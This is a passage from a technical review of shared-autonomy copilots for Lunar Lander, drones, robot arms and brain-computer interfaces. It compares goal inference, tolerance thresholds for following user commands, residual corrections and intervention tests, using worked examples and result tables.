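Bayesian inference gave the best results, followed by supervised prediction and then the raw command, but the size of the benefit depended on the copilot's tolerance for the pilot's mistakes. Reddy and colleagues conclude that designers should use a user model if they have one that is approximately correct, and supervised prediction if they know only the possible goals.

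The laggy pilot suits Bayesian inference because it is basically a good player. The estimates of the landing site were highly accurate, even though the pilot's repeated commands should make the copilot overconfident. The comparison left out the sensor pilot, whose commands fit the standard user model badly.

Memory may explain part of the ranking. The Bayesian and supervised versions both use all the commands so far, while the raw-command version uses only the current one. An explicit goal might help partly because it compactly summarizes earlier commands. Reddy and colleagues say that a recurrent copilot could in principle use earlier commands too, but that a copilot without memory worked better on their tasks.

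Later systems combine learned control with explicit goal inference. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* describes ARAS, a robot-arm copilot for people who can give only a few simple commands. It infers the user's most likely goal from those commands and an overhead camera, and a deep Q-network then chooses the arm's actions for that goal. The success rate rose from 86% with manual control to 92.8% with the copilot, and users needed fewer keystrokes.

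Giving the network only the most likely goal hides whether that goal has a probability of 51% or 99%. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) instead give the network the probabilities of all the goals, together with information such as how close the obstacles are. The network then sets the blending weight *w*. The inference starts with a version of the noisily rational user model in which the penalty for a command is 70% error in direction and 30% error in size. Training then uses rewards from the task to adjust the inference so that it leads to better control. They also prove that using all the probabilities has no advantage over using the most likely goal if every goal calls for the same amount of help.

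They tested this copilot, BRACE, against two others: Reddy and colleagues' deep Q-learning copilot, chosen as the standard example of learning intent implicitly, and a more recent one called IDA. They report a 6.3% higher success rate and 41% better path efficiency than these methods. Those figures cover both comparisons, so they don't isolate the advantage of explicit goal probabilities over raw commands. BRACE also shares control differently from Reddy and colleagues' copilot, by averaging actions instead of selecting one.

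### Whether the copilot adapts to its user

If the copilot learns what a particular user's commands mean, it should help that user more than it helps others. Reddy and colleagues tested this by training copilots with different simulated pilots in Lunar Lander and then swapping the pilots. The table shows the percentage of correct landings in 100 episodes. The last row shows the pilots' success rates when flying alone, from a separate test.

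| Copilot trained with | Tested with no pilot | Tested with sensor pilot | Tested with laggy pilot | Tested with noisy pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 2 | 2 | 29 | 4 |
| Sensor pilot | 18 | 46 | 31 | 23 |
| Laggy pilot | 0 | 0 | 31 | 23 |
| Noisy pilot | 10 | 10 | 38 | 21 |
| (no copilot) | – | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The sensor pilot's column shows the clearest evidence of adaptation. The copilot has to learn to interpret this pilot's commands as directions to the site. The copilot trained with this pilot landed correctly 46% of the time, and no other copilot exceeded 10%.

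Reddy and colleagues also point out that the copilot trained with the sensor pilot helps the other pilots less. The noisy pilot, for instance, had a success rate of 23% with it, but did no better with the copilot trained for it, at 21%. The laggy pilot also did about equally well with every copilot, and a difference like 31% versus 38% could easily be chance with only 100 episodes. The results therefore suggest that training with the right pilot matters when that pilot uses commands in an unusual way, but give no sign that it matters for two good players with different handicaps.

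The sensor pilot's 46% is uncertain, because in the paper's main test a copilot trained with the same pilot for 800 episodes succeeded only 6% of the time. Reddy and colleagues don't explain the difference. In at least one experiment they changed the feedback reward to get better results with the sensor pilot, and that might explain the difference.

They take the first row as support for pretraining without a user, because the copilot trained without a pilot helped the laggy pilot about as much as the copilot trained with the laggy pilot did. The copilot trained without a pilot had only seen the command "do nothing", so the improvement presumably came from steadier flight and from staying close to the pilot's commands. However, the noisy pilot did worse with this copilot, landing correctly in only 4% of episodes, compared with 15% when flying alone.

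Sha and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind for their robot-arm copilot, with 1,000 simulated trials for each combination of pilot, copilot and task. Their copilot also observes the raw command and trains on a general reward plus a success signal. The general reward includes penalties for pressing too hard and bonuses for lining up the parts. The copilot adds a correction to the command instead of choosing from a list of actions.

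The choice of training pilot made a large difference. One copilot trained with a neural network that imitated people, and another with the pilot that replays stretches of recorded commands. On a peg-insertion task, an expert pilot scored 0.99 out of 1 alone, 0.93 with the copilot trained on replayed commands, and 0.44 with the one trained on the imitation network. Sha and colleagues explain that the imitation network failed in unfamiliar situations, so the copilot trained with it rarely succeeded during training and learned behaviour that earned only the general reward.

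The copilot trained on replayed commands worked with pilots that were not in its training data. In threading a nut onto a bolt, it raised the laggy pilot's score from 0.49 to 0.65 and the noisy pilot's from 0.24 to 0.69. Each copilot trained for a single assembly job, so it had much less to learn about what the user wanted than about how to do the job precisely, which probably helped it generalize to new pilots.

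### Memory, feedback and changing users

A copilot that sees only the current command can lose information about what the user wants. If someone presses "left" for a second and then lets go, the copilot has only "no command" to act on until the next press. Reddy and colleagues expect that inferring intent in general will require memory, which could come from adding several recent observations to the current one or from using a recurrent network.

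This weakness doesn't show in the drone task because the drone's position serves as a memory. With assistance, people tended to turn the camera toward the object first and then let the copilot fly. Once the drone faced the right way, the copilot only needed to keep it there. It didn't have to interpret the keypresses either, since in this study the machine executed every command as given and the copilot acted only when the user pressed nothing. The study is good evidence that people and copilots can divide a task, but it does little to show that the copilot learned to infer intent from commands.

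Reddy and colleagues call the need for human data the method's major weakness. At up to 20 seconds each, the 800 training episodes with the sensor pilot would take a person as much as four and a half hours, with a success signal after each one. Pretraining reduces that time but requires a simulator, and good simulators are hard to build for many real tasks. The simulator is also a model of the dynamics, so designers who use pretraining still have to provide one, even though the copilot itself may not need it.

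Sha and colleagues accept that requirement and train entirely in simulation, where the program can detect success. They also have to record a little human control and tune the simulated robot's motors, friction and weight distribution to match the real one. They tested the copilot on a real arm with 16 people, 12 of them novices. It raised the success rate in nut threading by up to 30%, and participants generally reported a lower workload. In the peg task, it steadied the gripper above the peg and let the user decide when to grasp.

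Users also change while the copilot learns. Q-learning treats the user as part of the environment and normally assumes that the environment behaves consistently. Suppose a pilot stops making small corrections after discovering that the copilot keeps the craft level. The replay memory still contains the old episodes, in which letting go of the keys meant something else. Reddy and colleagues suggest modelling this adaptation explicitly, and Sha and colleagues suggest updating the simulated user as the real one changes, but neither group has tested its suggestion.

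A copilot without a list of goals can still be unprepared for some goals. Its values are averages over whatever users wanted during training, so a user who wants an unlisted third pad is no better off than with a Bayesian copilot. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* similarly argues that methods that correct individual actions may struggle with tasks unlike those they were trained on. There is also no list to check for a missing goal.

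### Brain-computer interfaces

In a brain-computer interface, commands are unreliable because a decoder has to estimate the intended movement from brain signals, which are especially noisy when recorded from outside the skull. A copilot that learns from these commands does not need to separate the user's mistakes from the decoder's, as long as the commands still carry some information about the goal.

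Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested copilots for such an interface in a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), participants wore a cap that recorded their brain's electrical activity (EEG), and a decoder translated the signals into movements of a cursor or a robot arm. The copilot used these decoded movements and computer vision, but not eye tracking, to infer what the person wanted. The cursor and the arm had separate copilots.

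The four participants included one man who was paralysed from the waist down. In the cursor task, they had to reach eight targets and stay on each for at least half a second. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports that the paralysed participant performed 3.9 times better with the copilot and the others 2.1 times better. In the other task, they used the robot arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table. The paralysed participant finished it in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete it without the copilot.

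These improvements are large, but the tasks favoured a copilot. There were so few targets or blocks that even a poor signal could be enough to identify the right one, and the remaining movement was predictable. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the neuroengineer Eduardo Fernández calls the work a preliminary proof of concept. He points out that it involved a single patient and no control group, and that the researchers did not design the tasks to resemble everyday activities.

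## Choosing the high-value action closest to the command

Once a copilot has learned the value of each action, it still needs a rule for how closely to follow the user's commands. Always executing the highest-value action would often mean ignoring the command, and people steer worse when that happens. But a copilot that always executed the command would be no help. Reddy and colleagues propose a compromise between the two.

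The copilot executes the action *a* with the highest similarity f(a, a_h) to the command, among all actions that satisfy

Q′(s̃, a) ≥ (1 − α) Q′(s̃, a*)

Here *a** is the action with the highest value, and Q′ is the action value after subtracting the lowest value in that state:

Q′(s̃, a) = Q(s̃, a) − min Q(s̃, a′)

where the minimum covers every available action *a′*. The tolerance α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much value the copilot may give up to stay close to the user. The actions that pass the test make up the high-value set. Put another way, an action may fall short of the best one by at most a share α of the gap between the best value and the worst. If the values run from 0 to 10 and α is 0.4, it may fall short by 4.

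The similarity function f depends on the controls. In Lunar Lander, each action combines a steering setting with a main-engine setting, and f is the number of these settings (0, 1 or 2) that match the user's command.

Suppose the craft is falling and the pilot steers left without firing the main engine, so the command is (left, off). The table gives made-up values for the six actions. The last column shows the lowest tolerance at which each action passes.

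| Action (steering, main engine) | Value | Settings that match the command | Passes if α is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| (left, off) | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| (left, on) | 6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| (off, off) | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| (off, on) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| (right, off) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (right, on) | 7 | 0 | 0.3 |

With α at 0, only (off, on) passes, so the copilot executes it and overrides both of the pilot's settings. With α at 0.4, an action needs a value of at least 6. Three actions pass, and the copilot executes (left, on) because it is the only one that shares a setting with the command. This keeps the pilot's turn to the left and adds the main engine to slow the fall. With α at 0.8, an action needs a value of at least 2, so the command itself passes and the copilot executes it unchanged.

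With α at 1, every action passes, so the copilot always executes the command. With α at 0, the copilot always takes the highest-value action, but the command can still affect which action that is, because the command is part of s̃ and the values depend on s̃. A copilot with zero tolerance therefore uses the command only as evidence about what the user wants, while one with a higher tolerance also tries to match it.

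The copilot subtracts the lowest value because the test would otherwise fail when all values are negative. If every value in the example were 20 lower, the best would be −10. Without the subtraction, a tolerance of 0.4 would require a value of at least 0.6 × −10 = −6, so no action would pass. With the subtraction, the worst action always has a Q′ of 0 and the best action always passes. If all actions are equally good, they all pass, and the copilot executes the command even when α is 0.

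Changing the units of the reward doesn't affect the result of the test. Multiplying every value by 3 multiplies both sides by 3, and adding 50 to every value has no effect because the subtraction removes it. Reddy and colleagues chose this form for that reason. A designer can therefore score a game in hundreds of points or in fractions of a point without adjusting α.

The idea of minimal intervention comes from driver-assistance systems that change the driver's steering only as much as safety requires. Those systems need an explicit description of the road's edges and of how other cars behave. Here, the learned values replace that description.

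This copilot also avoids the main danger of blending, because it never averages two actions. In the earlier example of the drone and the tree, flying straight ahead would have a very low value, so the copilot would discard it. It would keep both swerves as options and execute the one the user commanded.

### The effect of the worst action

Now suppose that (right, off) would tip the craft over, so its value is −90 instead of 0, and the other values stay the same. Subtracting the minimum, −90, adds 90 to every value, which gives the best action a Q′ of 100 and the command (left, off) a Q′ of 92. With α at 0.4, an action needs a Q′ of only 60, so the copilot now executes the command, as it would at any α of 0.08 or more.

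The command is still 8 points worse than the best action, and it passes only because a different action, which the pilot did not ask for, has become much worse. The copilot still blocks that disastrous action, since the worst action never passes unless α is 1 or all the values are equal. But it lets more mediocre commands through when one of the available actions would be disastrous.

The copilot also becomes strict when the available actions differ little in value. After a "hover" command in the earlier example with two landing pads, moving left and moving right are each worth 8.145, hovering is worth 8.1, and cutting the motors is worth −10. Hovering is only 0.045 worse than the best action, a tiny share of the 18.145 gap between the best and worst actions, so the copilot allows it at almost any tolerance. If the designers remove the button that cuts the motors, hovering becomes the worst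 action available. The copilot then refuses to hover at every tolerance below 1, although hovering is still only 0.045 worse than the best action.

Other thresholds avoid this problem but have their own. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) study software that offers doctors several treatments of nearly equal value. They count a treatment as nearly equal if its value is within a set percentage of the best value achievable in the patient's current state. They prefer this to a fixed margin because a loss that a healthy patient can tolerate might be devastating for a sick one. Their definition requires that the best value never be negative.

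The next table applies three kinds of threshold to the Lunar Lander example when the user's command is (left, off). Each cell shows the action the copilot would execute.

| Change to the example | Within 4 points of the best value | At least 60% of the best value | At least 60% of the way from worst to best (α = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (left, on) | (left, on) | (left, on) |
| (right, off) falls to −90 | (left, on) | (left, on) | (left, off) |
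| Every value rises by 100 | (left, on) | (left, off) | (left, on) |
| Every value is 10 times larger | (off, on) | (left, on) | (left, on) |

Each threshold is sensitive to a change that does not affect the other two. A fixed margin makes sense if a point has a clear meaning, such as a second of delay, because the designer can then decide how many seconds a user may lose. A fixed margin is harder to choose for a learned value that mixes penalties for tilt with a bonus for landing.

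Javdani and colleagues' copilot penalises departures from the command. It chooses the action with the highest value after subtracting this penalty, so actions it would never choose, including the worst one, don't affect its choice.

Relying on the lowest value is riskier when the values are estimates. Reddy and colleagues' algorithm uses the same rule to select actions during training, so unless α is 1, the copilot doesn't execute the action it currently rates lowest. If that rating is far too low, the copilot gets little experience that would correct it, and meanwhile it accepts commands it should reject.

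### How small losses add up

The threshold limits how much value the copilot gives up in one step, assuming it acts optimally afterwards. Q-learning builds in this assumption. But the user keeps giving commands, and the copilot may give up some value at every step.

In *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, Song and Marrero (2026) express the largest possible total loss as the loss from the current choice plus the discounted loss from all later ones:

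L(s) = max { ℓ(s, a) + γ E[L(s′)] }

The maximum covers the actions that the user may choose. The one-step loss ℓ(s, a) is the best value minus the value of taking action *a* now and acting optimally afterwards. If no permitted action loses more than ε in one step, the total loss is at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

The total can reach 10 times the one-step limit when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and 100 times when γ is 0.99.

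The drone example shows that the total loss can reach this maximum. Suppose the copilot already knows that the user wants the left pad. Moving left is worth 9 and hovering is worth 8.1, so one hover loses 0.9. A user who hovers at every step never lands and gets no reward, so the total loss is 9, which equals 0.9 / (1 − 0.9). Cutting the motors is worth −10, so the gap between the best and worst actions is 19. A loss of 0.9 is less than 5% of that gap, so a copilot with α = 0.05 would let the user hover forever.

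Most users will lose far less than the maximum. A user's actual loss is the discounted sum of the one-step losses. This follows from the performance difference lemma (Kakade and Langford, 2002), which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) restates. A user who hovers twice and then flies to the pad loses 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.71. A user who usually gives the best command loses little even if the tolerance is high.

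To guarantee a good total reward, the copilot has to account for later choices when it decides which actions to allow now. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, do this for software that recommends a set of actions to a person at each step. They look for sets whose value stays close to the optimum even if the person always picks the worst action on offer. In a web navigation task, people who received these hints did better than people without hints and better than the computer alone.

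Tang and colleagues point out that a threshold on the optimal action values gives no such guarantee, because those values assume perfect choices afterwards. They instead test each action using its value if the worst permitted choices follow. This test can lead to a contradiction when a situation can repeat. Suppose the drone is directly above the pad its user wants, landing is worth 10, and the copilot permits any action that loses at most 15%. If the copilot forbids hovering, a single hover would only delay the landing by one step, so hovering is worth 9 and should be permitted. If the copilot permits hovering, the user might hover forever, so hovering is worth 0 and should be forbidden.

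They prove that a consistent answer always exists when situations never repeat and rewards are never negative. They also give a stricter test that guarantees the total in tasks where situations do repeat. In the drone example, that test would forbid hovering at any margin below 100%, even though users may reasonably want to hover.

A guarantee that limits total loss can leave more freedom when there are few decisions. Song and Marrero applied theirs to a model of blood-pressure treatment with ten yearly decisions, limiting the total loss to 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days in full health. They could still offer a choice of treatments to 93.6% of the roughly 32 million American adults for whom the model allowed more than one. A game of Lunar Lander, by contrast, can involve 1,000 decisions. Their method also requires a range of plausible models of what each action does, a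 requirement Reddy and colleagues set out to avoid.

It isn't obvious that a copilot should prevent these losses. A drone user might hover because someone is standing on the pad, which the copilot may have no way of knowing. The copilot calculates the loss from its own values, which reflect what users usually wanted in training. One reason to have a tolerance is that the user may know something the values leave out.

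### Ties, similarity and the number of actions

Because f can only be 0, 1 or 2 in Lunar Lander, several actions often tie for closest to the command. In the worked example with α at 0.6, the command fails but (left, on) and (off, off) both pass, and each shares one setting with the command. With α at 0.3, only (off, on) and (right, on) pass, and neither shares a setting with the command. The formula doesn't specify how to break ties. At 0.3, a program that took the last tied action on the list would steer right when the pilot had pressed left, and would lose 3 points. Choosing the tied action with the highest value avoids this, and gives (left, on) at 0.6 and (off, on) at 0.3.

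Counting matches is also a crude measure of closeness. It treats "off" and "right" as equally far from "left", although most pilots would probably rather lose a turn than get the opposite one. Scoring left, off and right as −1, 0 and 1 and measuring the distance between the scores would fix that. Both settings also count equally, but a pilot who cares mainly about direction would want f to give more weight to steering than to the engine.

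The function f also does not depend on the situation. Switching the main engine off may decide whether the craft survives when it is just above the ground, but hardly matters when it is high up. f also measures only how far each action departs from the command, whereas Tan and colleagues' method limits how often departures occur.

To apply the rule, the copilot needs the value of every action to find the best, the worst, and the one closest to the user's command that is good enough. Lunar Lander has six actions, and the drone task has 18, because each action combines one of six movements with one of three rotations. A robot arm with seven joints and ten possible speeds for each joint would have ten million. With continuous controls, such as a joystick, the copilot would have to search for the best and worst actions, and then for the closest point in a set of unknown shape, many times a second.

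Schaff and Walter argue that methods of this kind don't scale to complicated real environments because they are restricted to discrete actions. Their copilot instead adds a continuous correction to the user's command. Designers can keep the number of discrete actions small, but this limits what users can ask for. The drone's pilots, for example, could not fly forward and left at the same time.

### Results with simulated pilots

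Reddy and colleagues tested the rule in Lunar Lander with the laggy, noisy and sensor pilots, using a different tolerance for each. They averaged the results with a copilot over the last 100 episodes of each of ten training runs.

| Pilot | α | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 0.8 | 15.0% | 28.7% | 75.0% | 18.6% |
| Noisy | 0.5 | 15.0% | 24.0% | 70.0% | 16.0% |
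| Sensor | 0.2 | 0% | 6.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| None (copilot only) | 0 | – | 2.6% | – | 15.6% |

Every pilot did better with the copilot than without it, and each pilot-copilot team landed correctly more often than the copilot alone. With the laggy pilot, the team also used less fuel and flew more stable paths. That team's success rate was 26 percentage points higher than the copilot's, while its crash rate was only 3 points higher.

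The copilot was much better at preventing crashes than at producing correct landings. With the laggy pilot, crashes fell by 56 percentage points but successes rose by only 14. More than half of the assisted episodes ended in neither a crash nor a success, for example because the craft came to rest in the wrong place or ran out of time. The same was true of the noisy pilot. Every team's success rate was far below the 72% achieved by the program that could see the landing site.

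The sensor pilot improved only slightly. Reddy and colleagues say its success rate did not substantially increase, and the pilot and copilot together still crashed in almost two thirds of episodes.

Another experiment varied the tolerance, after the feedback part of the reward had been changed to improve results with the sensor pilot. A tolerance of about 0.5 was best for the laggy and noisy pilots, and 0 was best for the sensor pilot.

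The laggy and noisy pilots are good players with a handicap, so many of their commands are good actions. If the tolerance α is 0, the copilot overrides these whenever it rates another action even slightly higher, and if α is 1, it corrects nothing. An intermediate α lets it keep the reasonable commands and block the worst mistakes.

The sensor pilot's commands, by contrast, are useful only as signals of where the site is. Each one includes "main engine off", so a copilot that stays close to them will often leave the engine off and let the craft fall. With α at 0, the copilot can use the commands to find the site without having to imitate them. Any tolerance above 0 relies on the assumption that a good action is likely to be close to the user's command, and that assumption fails for the sensor pilot.

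Designers need to know what kind of commands a user gives before they can choose a good tolerance, α. Reddy and colleagues knew this for their simulated pilots and could try many settings, but testing each setting with a real person takes up that person's time. The best α may also depend on the reward, since the laggy pilot's main test used 0.8 but about 0.5 was best after the reward changed. Reddy and colleagues say users could adjust α themselves, but in their studies with people, the researchers set it.

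### Results with people

Twelve people (average age 24) played Lunar Lander with and without a copilot. After 20 practice episodes, each person played 30 episodes in each condition. The researchers varied which condition came first so that practice would not favour either one. They also made the craft's legs sturdier because the standard game was too hard for people.

Reddy and colleagues set α at 0.6, based on their judgement of the game's difficulty and the average player's skill, except when the player pressed no keys, when α was 0. Without this exception, the copilot would treat released keys as a command to do nothing and stay close to it. In the worked example, if the values stayed the same, the command (off, off) has a value of 4 and would pass with α at 0.6, so the craft would keep falling. With α at 0, the copilot fires the main engine instead. Players who wanted to do nothing could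 press an extra key, which counted as a command with α at 0.6.

With the copilot, all twelve players landed correctly significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both differences across the group). The craft came down smoothly and gradually, whereas people flying alone took winding paths with sudden drops and late corrections. Players and the copilot together also switched between actions faster than people did alone, which helped to stabilise the craft.

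Every player's team also succeeded significantly more often than the copilot alone (p < 0.01), but it crashed significantly more often. The extra crashes may be partly due to the tolerance of 0.6, which lets some bad commands through. They probably also happened because the teams had to reach a particular place, which takes riskier manoeuvres than staying upright. Whether the team is better than the copilot alone therefore depends on how bad a crash is compared with a landing in the wrong place, so the team is clearly better in a game but might not be with an expensive drone.

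The players' comments were generally positive, especially about avoiding crashes. They also found the copilot somewhat inconsistent and thought it stabilised the craft too aggressively, which slowed the descent. A hard threshold naturally causes inconsistency. If a command's value drifts from just above the threshold to just below it, the copilot will execute the command at one moment and override it at the next, although the situation has hardly changed.

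The study shows that this copilot helped people, but not how much of the help came from choosing actions close to the command. All twelve players used the same tolerance, and none tried a copilot that shared control in another way. The copilot also took over completely whenever players released the keys, so some of the improvement may have come from those moments.

The drone study had only four participants, who flew 20 times in each condition after two practice flights. Each flight lasted at most 30 seconds. Landing off the pad or leaving the permitted area counted as a crash.

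People rarely reached the pad on their own but did so consistently with the copilot. As a group, they succeeded more and crashed less with its help (p < 0.01 for both). As in Lunar Lander, every human-copilot team both succeeded and crashed more often than the copilot alone. Reddy and colleagues call the evidence mainly anecdotal because the group was small.

The study also didn't test the rule's central idea, which is that the copilot should look for a good action close to a bad command. The researchers set α to 1 whenever the user pressed a key and to 0 otherwise, so control only switched between the user and the copilot.

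An intermediate tolerance might have been useful in this task. When a user pressed only the camera-rotation key, the command was to hover and rotate, and the drone did so. If hovering had failed the value test, the copilot could have kept the rotation while flying toward the pad, because that action shares one of its two settings with the command. With the study's settings, users had to stop rotating the camera before the copilot could fly the drone to the pad.

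## Making the smallest correction that meets requirements common to all goals

Reddy and colleagues' copilot needs scores from the user's own task to learn which actions are good. A copilot doesn't need those scores if it only has to prevent outcomes that no user wants, such as a crash. It then has to prevent those outcomes while changing the user's commands as little as possible.

Like Reddy and colleagues' rule, this approach grew out of driver assistance. In *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*, Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues (2017) describe a car in which the driver steers while a planner looks for a safe path that stays close to the driver's input. They tested it in simulations of left turns across traffic, passing on busy streets, and sharp turns on a race track. Such planners are given a model of how the car responds to the controls, and they can use the road to narrow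 the choice of paths because nearly every driver wants to stay on it.

Many machines have no equivalent of a road. For example, a person in a robotic leg brace may want to wander around, as Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) note in *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*. Their copilot doesn't infer a goal or model the user. At each step, it predicts where each input in an evenly spaced grid would take the machine over a short period. It rejects the inputs that lead somewhere unsafe and executes the remaining one closest to the user's command.

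The predictions come from a model fit to recorded data, so the researchers don't have to work out the dynamics by hand. Because the model is linear, it is fast enough to check more than 10,000 inputs at every step, with 100 steps a second for a simulated balancing robot and 60 for a simulated race car.

The copilot rounds even a safe command to the nearest point on the grid, so it can change each control by up to half the grid's spacing. A grid of 10,000 inputs allows 100 settings per control when there are two controls, and few people would notice the rounding, but it allows only 10 per control when there are four. The copilot also assumes that each input stays constant when it predicts the outcome. If a driver approaching a bend plans to turn in half a second, a copilot that looks one second ahead may reject "straight on", even though the driver was about to change it.

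Twenty people tried the copilot with both machines, with no task except to avoid unsafe areas. Broad and colleagues found that the copilot made control safer, and that users were satisfied and reported little frustration. Because nobody had a goal to reach, the study could not test whether the copilot helps people reach one.

The same group tried a stricter rule in 2018. As Schaff and Walter describe it, that earlier copilot executed a command only if it was close enough to an optimal controller's action. Finding that action required the user's reward function, which the 2019 copilot does not need.

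### A correction with a floor on reward

Schaff and Walter also do without a model of the dynamics. Their copilot learns a correction *a_r*, and the machine executes the sum of the command and the correction:

a = a_h + a_r

The technique, residual policy learning, normally improves a controller that an engineer has written. Here the user takes the place of that controller.

A copilot that only had to avoid crashes could cancel every command and keep the vehicle still. Schaff and Walter therefore look for the copilot that makes the smallest corrections, on average, while earning enough of the goal-independent reward:

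minimise E[‖a_r‖] subject to J > d

Here ‖a_r‖ is the size of the correction, J is the expected discounted total of the goal-independent reward, and *d* is the minimum allowed value of J, which the designers choose. In Lunar Lander, this reward penalises crashing, leaving the screen and using fuel, and encourages slow, upright flight.

The floor applies to the average over many episodes. Suppose a crash lowers the reward by 100, nothing else affects the reward, and discounting is negligible. With a floor of −5, the copilot can let just under 5% of flights crash. It may meet the floor by rescuing the pilots who are easiest to help, and the formula does not protect any particular user or flight.

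To train the copilot, Schaff and Walter turn the constrained problem into a single expression, its Lagrangian:

min over copilots, max over λ ≥ 0, of E[‖a_r‖] + λ(d − J)

The multiplier λ controls how heavily training weighs reward against the size of the corrections. While J is below the floor *d*, training raises λ, which pushes the copilot to earn more reward. When J is above *d*, training lowers λ, which pushes it to make smaller corrections. In each update, the size of the corrections has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the reward has a weight of λ/(1 + λ), so if λ is 4, the weights are 20% and 80%. The designers don't have to choose this trade-off themselves, because training finds the λ that fits their floor.

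Training takes 100 million steps. At 50 steps a second, a person would have to play Lunar Lander for about 23 days without a break, so simulated pilots have to stand in for people. The main copilot for Lunar Lander trained with the nine imitation pilots described earlier, and a copilot for a simulated drone trained with 14 more. The program switched between pilots at random, about once every 1,000 steps.

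### When the help hurt

Schaff and Walter trained one copilot with each type of pilot and tested every pairing for 1,000 episodes. In the drone task, the pilot has to fly to a floating target by setting the thrust and three turning forces, while the simulator adds small random disturbances. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of successes, then the percentage of crashes.

| Copilot trained with | Lander: laggy pilot | Lander: noisy pilot | Lander: imitation pilot | Drone: laggy pilot | Drone: noisy pilot | Drone: imitation pilot |
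|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no copilot) | 38.9 / 56.7 | 19.9 / 79.4 | 0.3 / 99.6 | 67.6 / 23.4 | 77.2 / 21.2 | 1.8 / 90.0 |
| Laggy pilot | 55.2 / 39.7 | 49.3 / 49.5 | 0.9 / 98.8 | 6.0 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 7.5 | 0.5 / 18.3 |
| Noisy pilot | 82.8 / 7.3 | 86.6 / 3.6 | 14.7 / 48.1 | 70.0 / 20.2 | 91.7 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 75.8 |
| Imitation pilots | 62.4 / 29.3 | 60.2 / 16.1 | 0.3 / 1.5 | 68.6 / 20.0 | 86.8 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.1 |

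In Lunar Lander, no copilot lowered a pilot's success rate, and every copilot reduced crashes. The copilot trained with the noisy pilot helped the laggy pilot more than the laggy pilot's own copilot did. Schaff and Walter suggest that this is because the noisy pilot's random actions expose a copilot to a wider range of situations.

The drone results were worse. The laggy pilot reached the target in 67.6% of flights without a copilot, but in only 6.0% with the copilot trained for it. With the same copilot, the noisy pilot's success rate fell from 77.2% to 0.8%. The copilot reduced crashes, as it was trained to do, but it held the drone so steady that in about 93% of the laggy pilot's flights, the drone neither crashed nor reached the target. The laggy pilot's average reward still rose with this copilot, from −24 to −0.3, which suggests that the reward gave little or no weight to reaching the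 target.

The imitation pilots show the same gap between safety and success. With the copilot trained for them, their crash rate fell from 99.6% to 1.5% in Lunar Lander and from 90.0% to 0.1% in the drone task. Yet their success rate stayed at 0.3% in Lunar Lander and fell from 1.8% to 0.3% in the drone task.

People made much better use of the same copilot. Sixteen participants played Lunar Lander with it and with a placebo copilot that never changed their commands, without knowing which was which. With the real copilot they landed correctly about 90% of the time, and every participant's success rate was significantly higher than with the placebo. The participants practised with each copilot before the test, and a person, unlike a network that has copied a novice, can learn to steer a craft that no longer tips over.

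The participants also tried a second task, flying to a point that could be anywhere on the screen, including the top corners. The copilot had trained only with pilots that were trying to land and had no information about which task a person was doing. Again, every participant succeeded significantly more often with the copilot. This is good evidence that a copilot without a goal can help with goals it wasn't trained on, at least when staying upright is the hard part of both tasks.

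In Reddy and colleagues' study, people succeeded between 30% and 80% of the time with a copilot that used task scores and adapted to each player. Schaff and Walter caution against a strict comparison because the two versions of the game had different controls and landing legs.

Another 16 people flew the simulated drone. Eleven of them crashed significantly less often with the copilot, but only seven reached the target significantly more often. Participants commonly observed that the copilot steadied the drone by overriding their commands, and more flights ran out of time. They still rated the copilot as more helpful and trustworthy than the placebo. The copilot's benefit was therefore weaker on the drone for people, as it was for simulated pilots, although no person's performance fell as badly as the laggy pilot's.

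### Replacing a command only when it is worse for every goal

A copilot that adjusts every command can get in the way even when the user is doing well. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (interventional diffusion assistance), McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) add a test for when the copilot may act. The copilot proposes an action *a_c*, and the machine executes it only if it is better than the user's command for every possible goal. Otherwise, it executes the command unchanged.

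The test adds up one vote per goal:

A(s, a_c, a_h) = (1/|G|) Σ sign[Q_g(s, a_c) − Q_g(s, a_h)]

where |G| is the number of goals, and the sign function is 1 if the copilot's action has the higher value for goal *g*, −1 if the command does, and 0 if they are equal. The copilot takes over only when this advantage A equals 1, its highest possible value.

In the drone example with two landing pads, suppose the user cuts the motors and the copilot proposes hovering. Hovering is worth 8.1 for either pad and cutting the motors is worth −10, so A is 1 and the drone hovers. If the user moves right and the copilot proposes left, the copilot's action is better for one pad and worse for the other, so A is 0 and the drone moves right. For the same reason, the drone hovers if the user commands "hover" and the copilot proposes left. This avoids the odd result described earlier, where Reddy and colleagues'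 threshold rules out hovering.

The votes don't measure how much better one action is than the other. If the copilot's action is better by 0.001 for every goal, the copilot overrides the user for almost no benefit. If its action would prevent a disaster for 999 goals out of 1,000 but is slightly worse for the remaining goal, A is 0.998 and the user's command is executed.

Adding a goal to the list can only make the copilot intervene less often, because its action must also be better for that goal. Leaving out the user's real goal can make the copilot intervene more often and override a good command.

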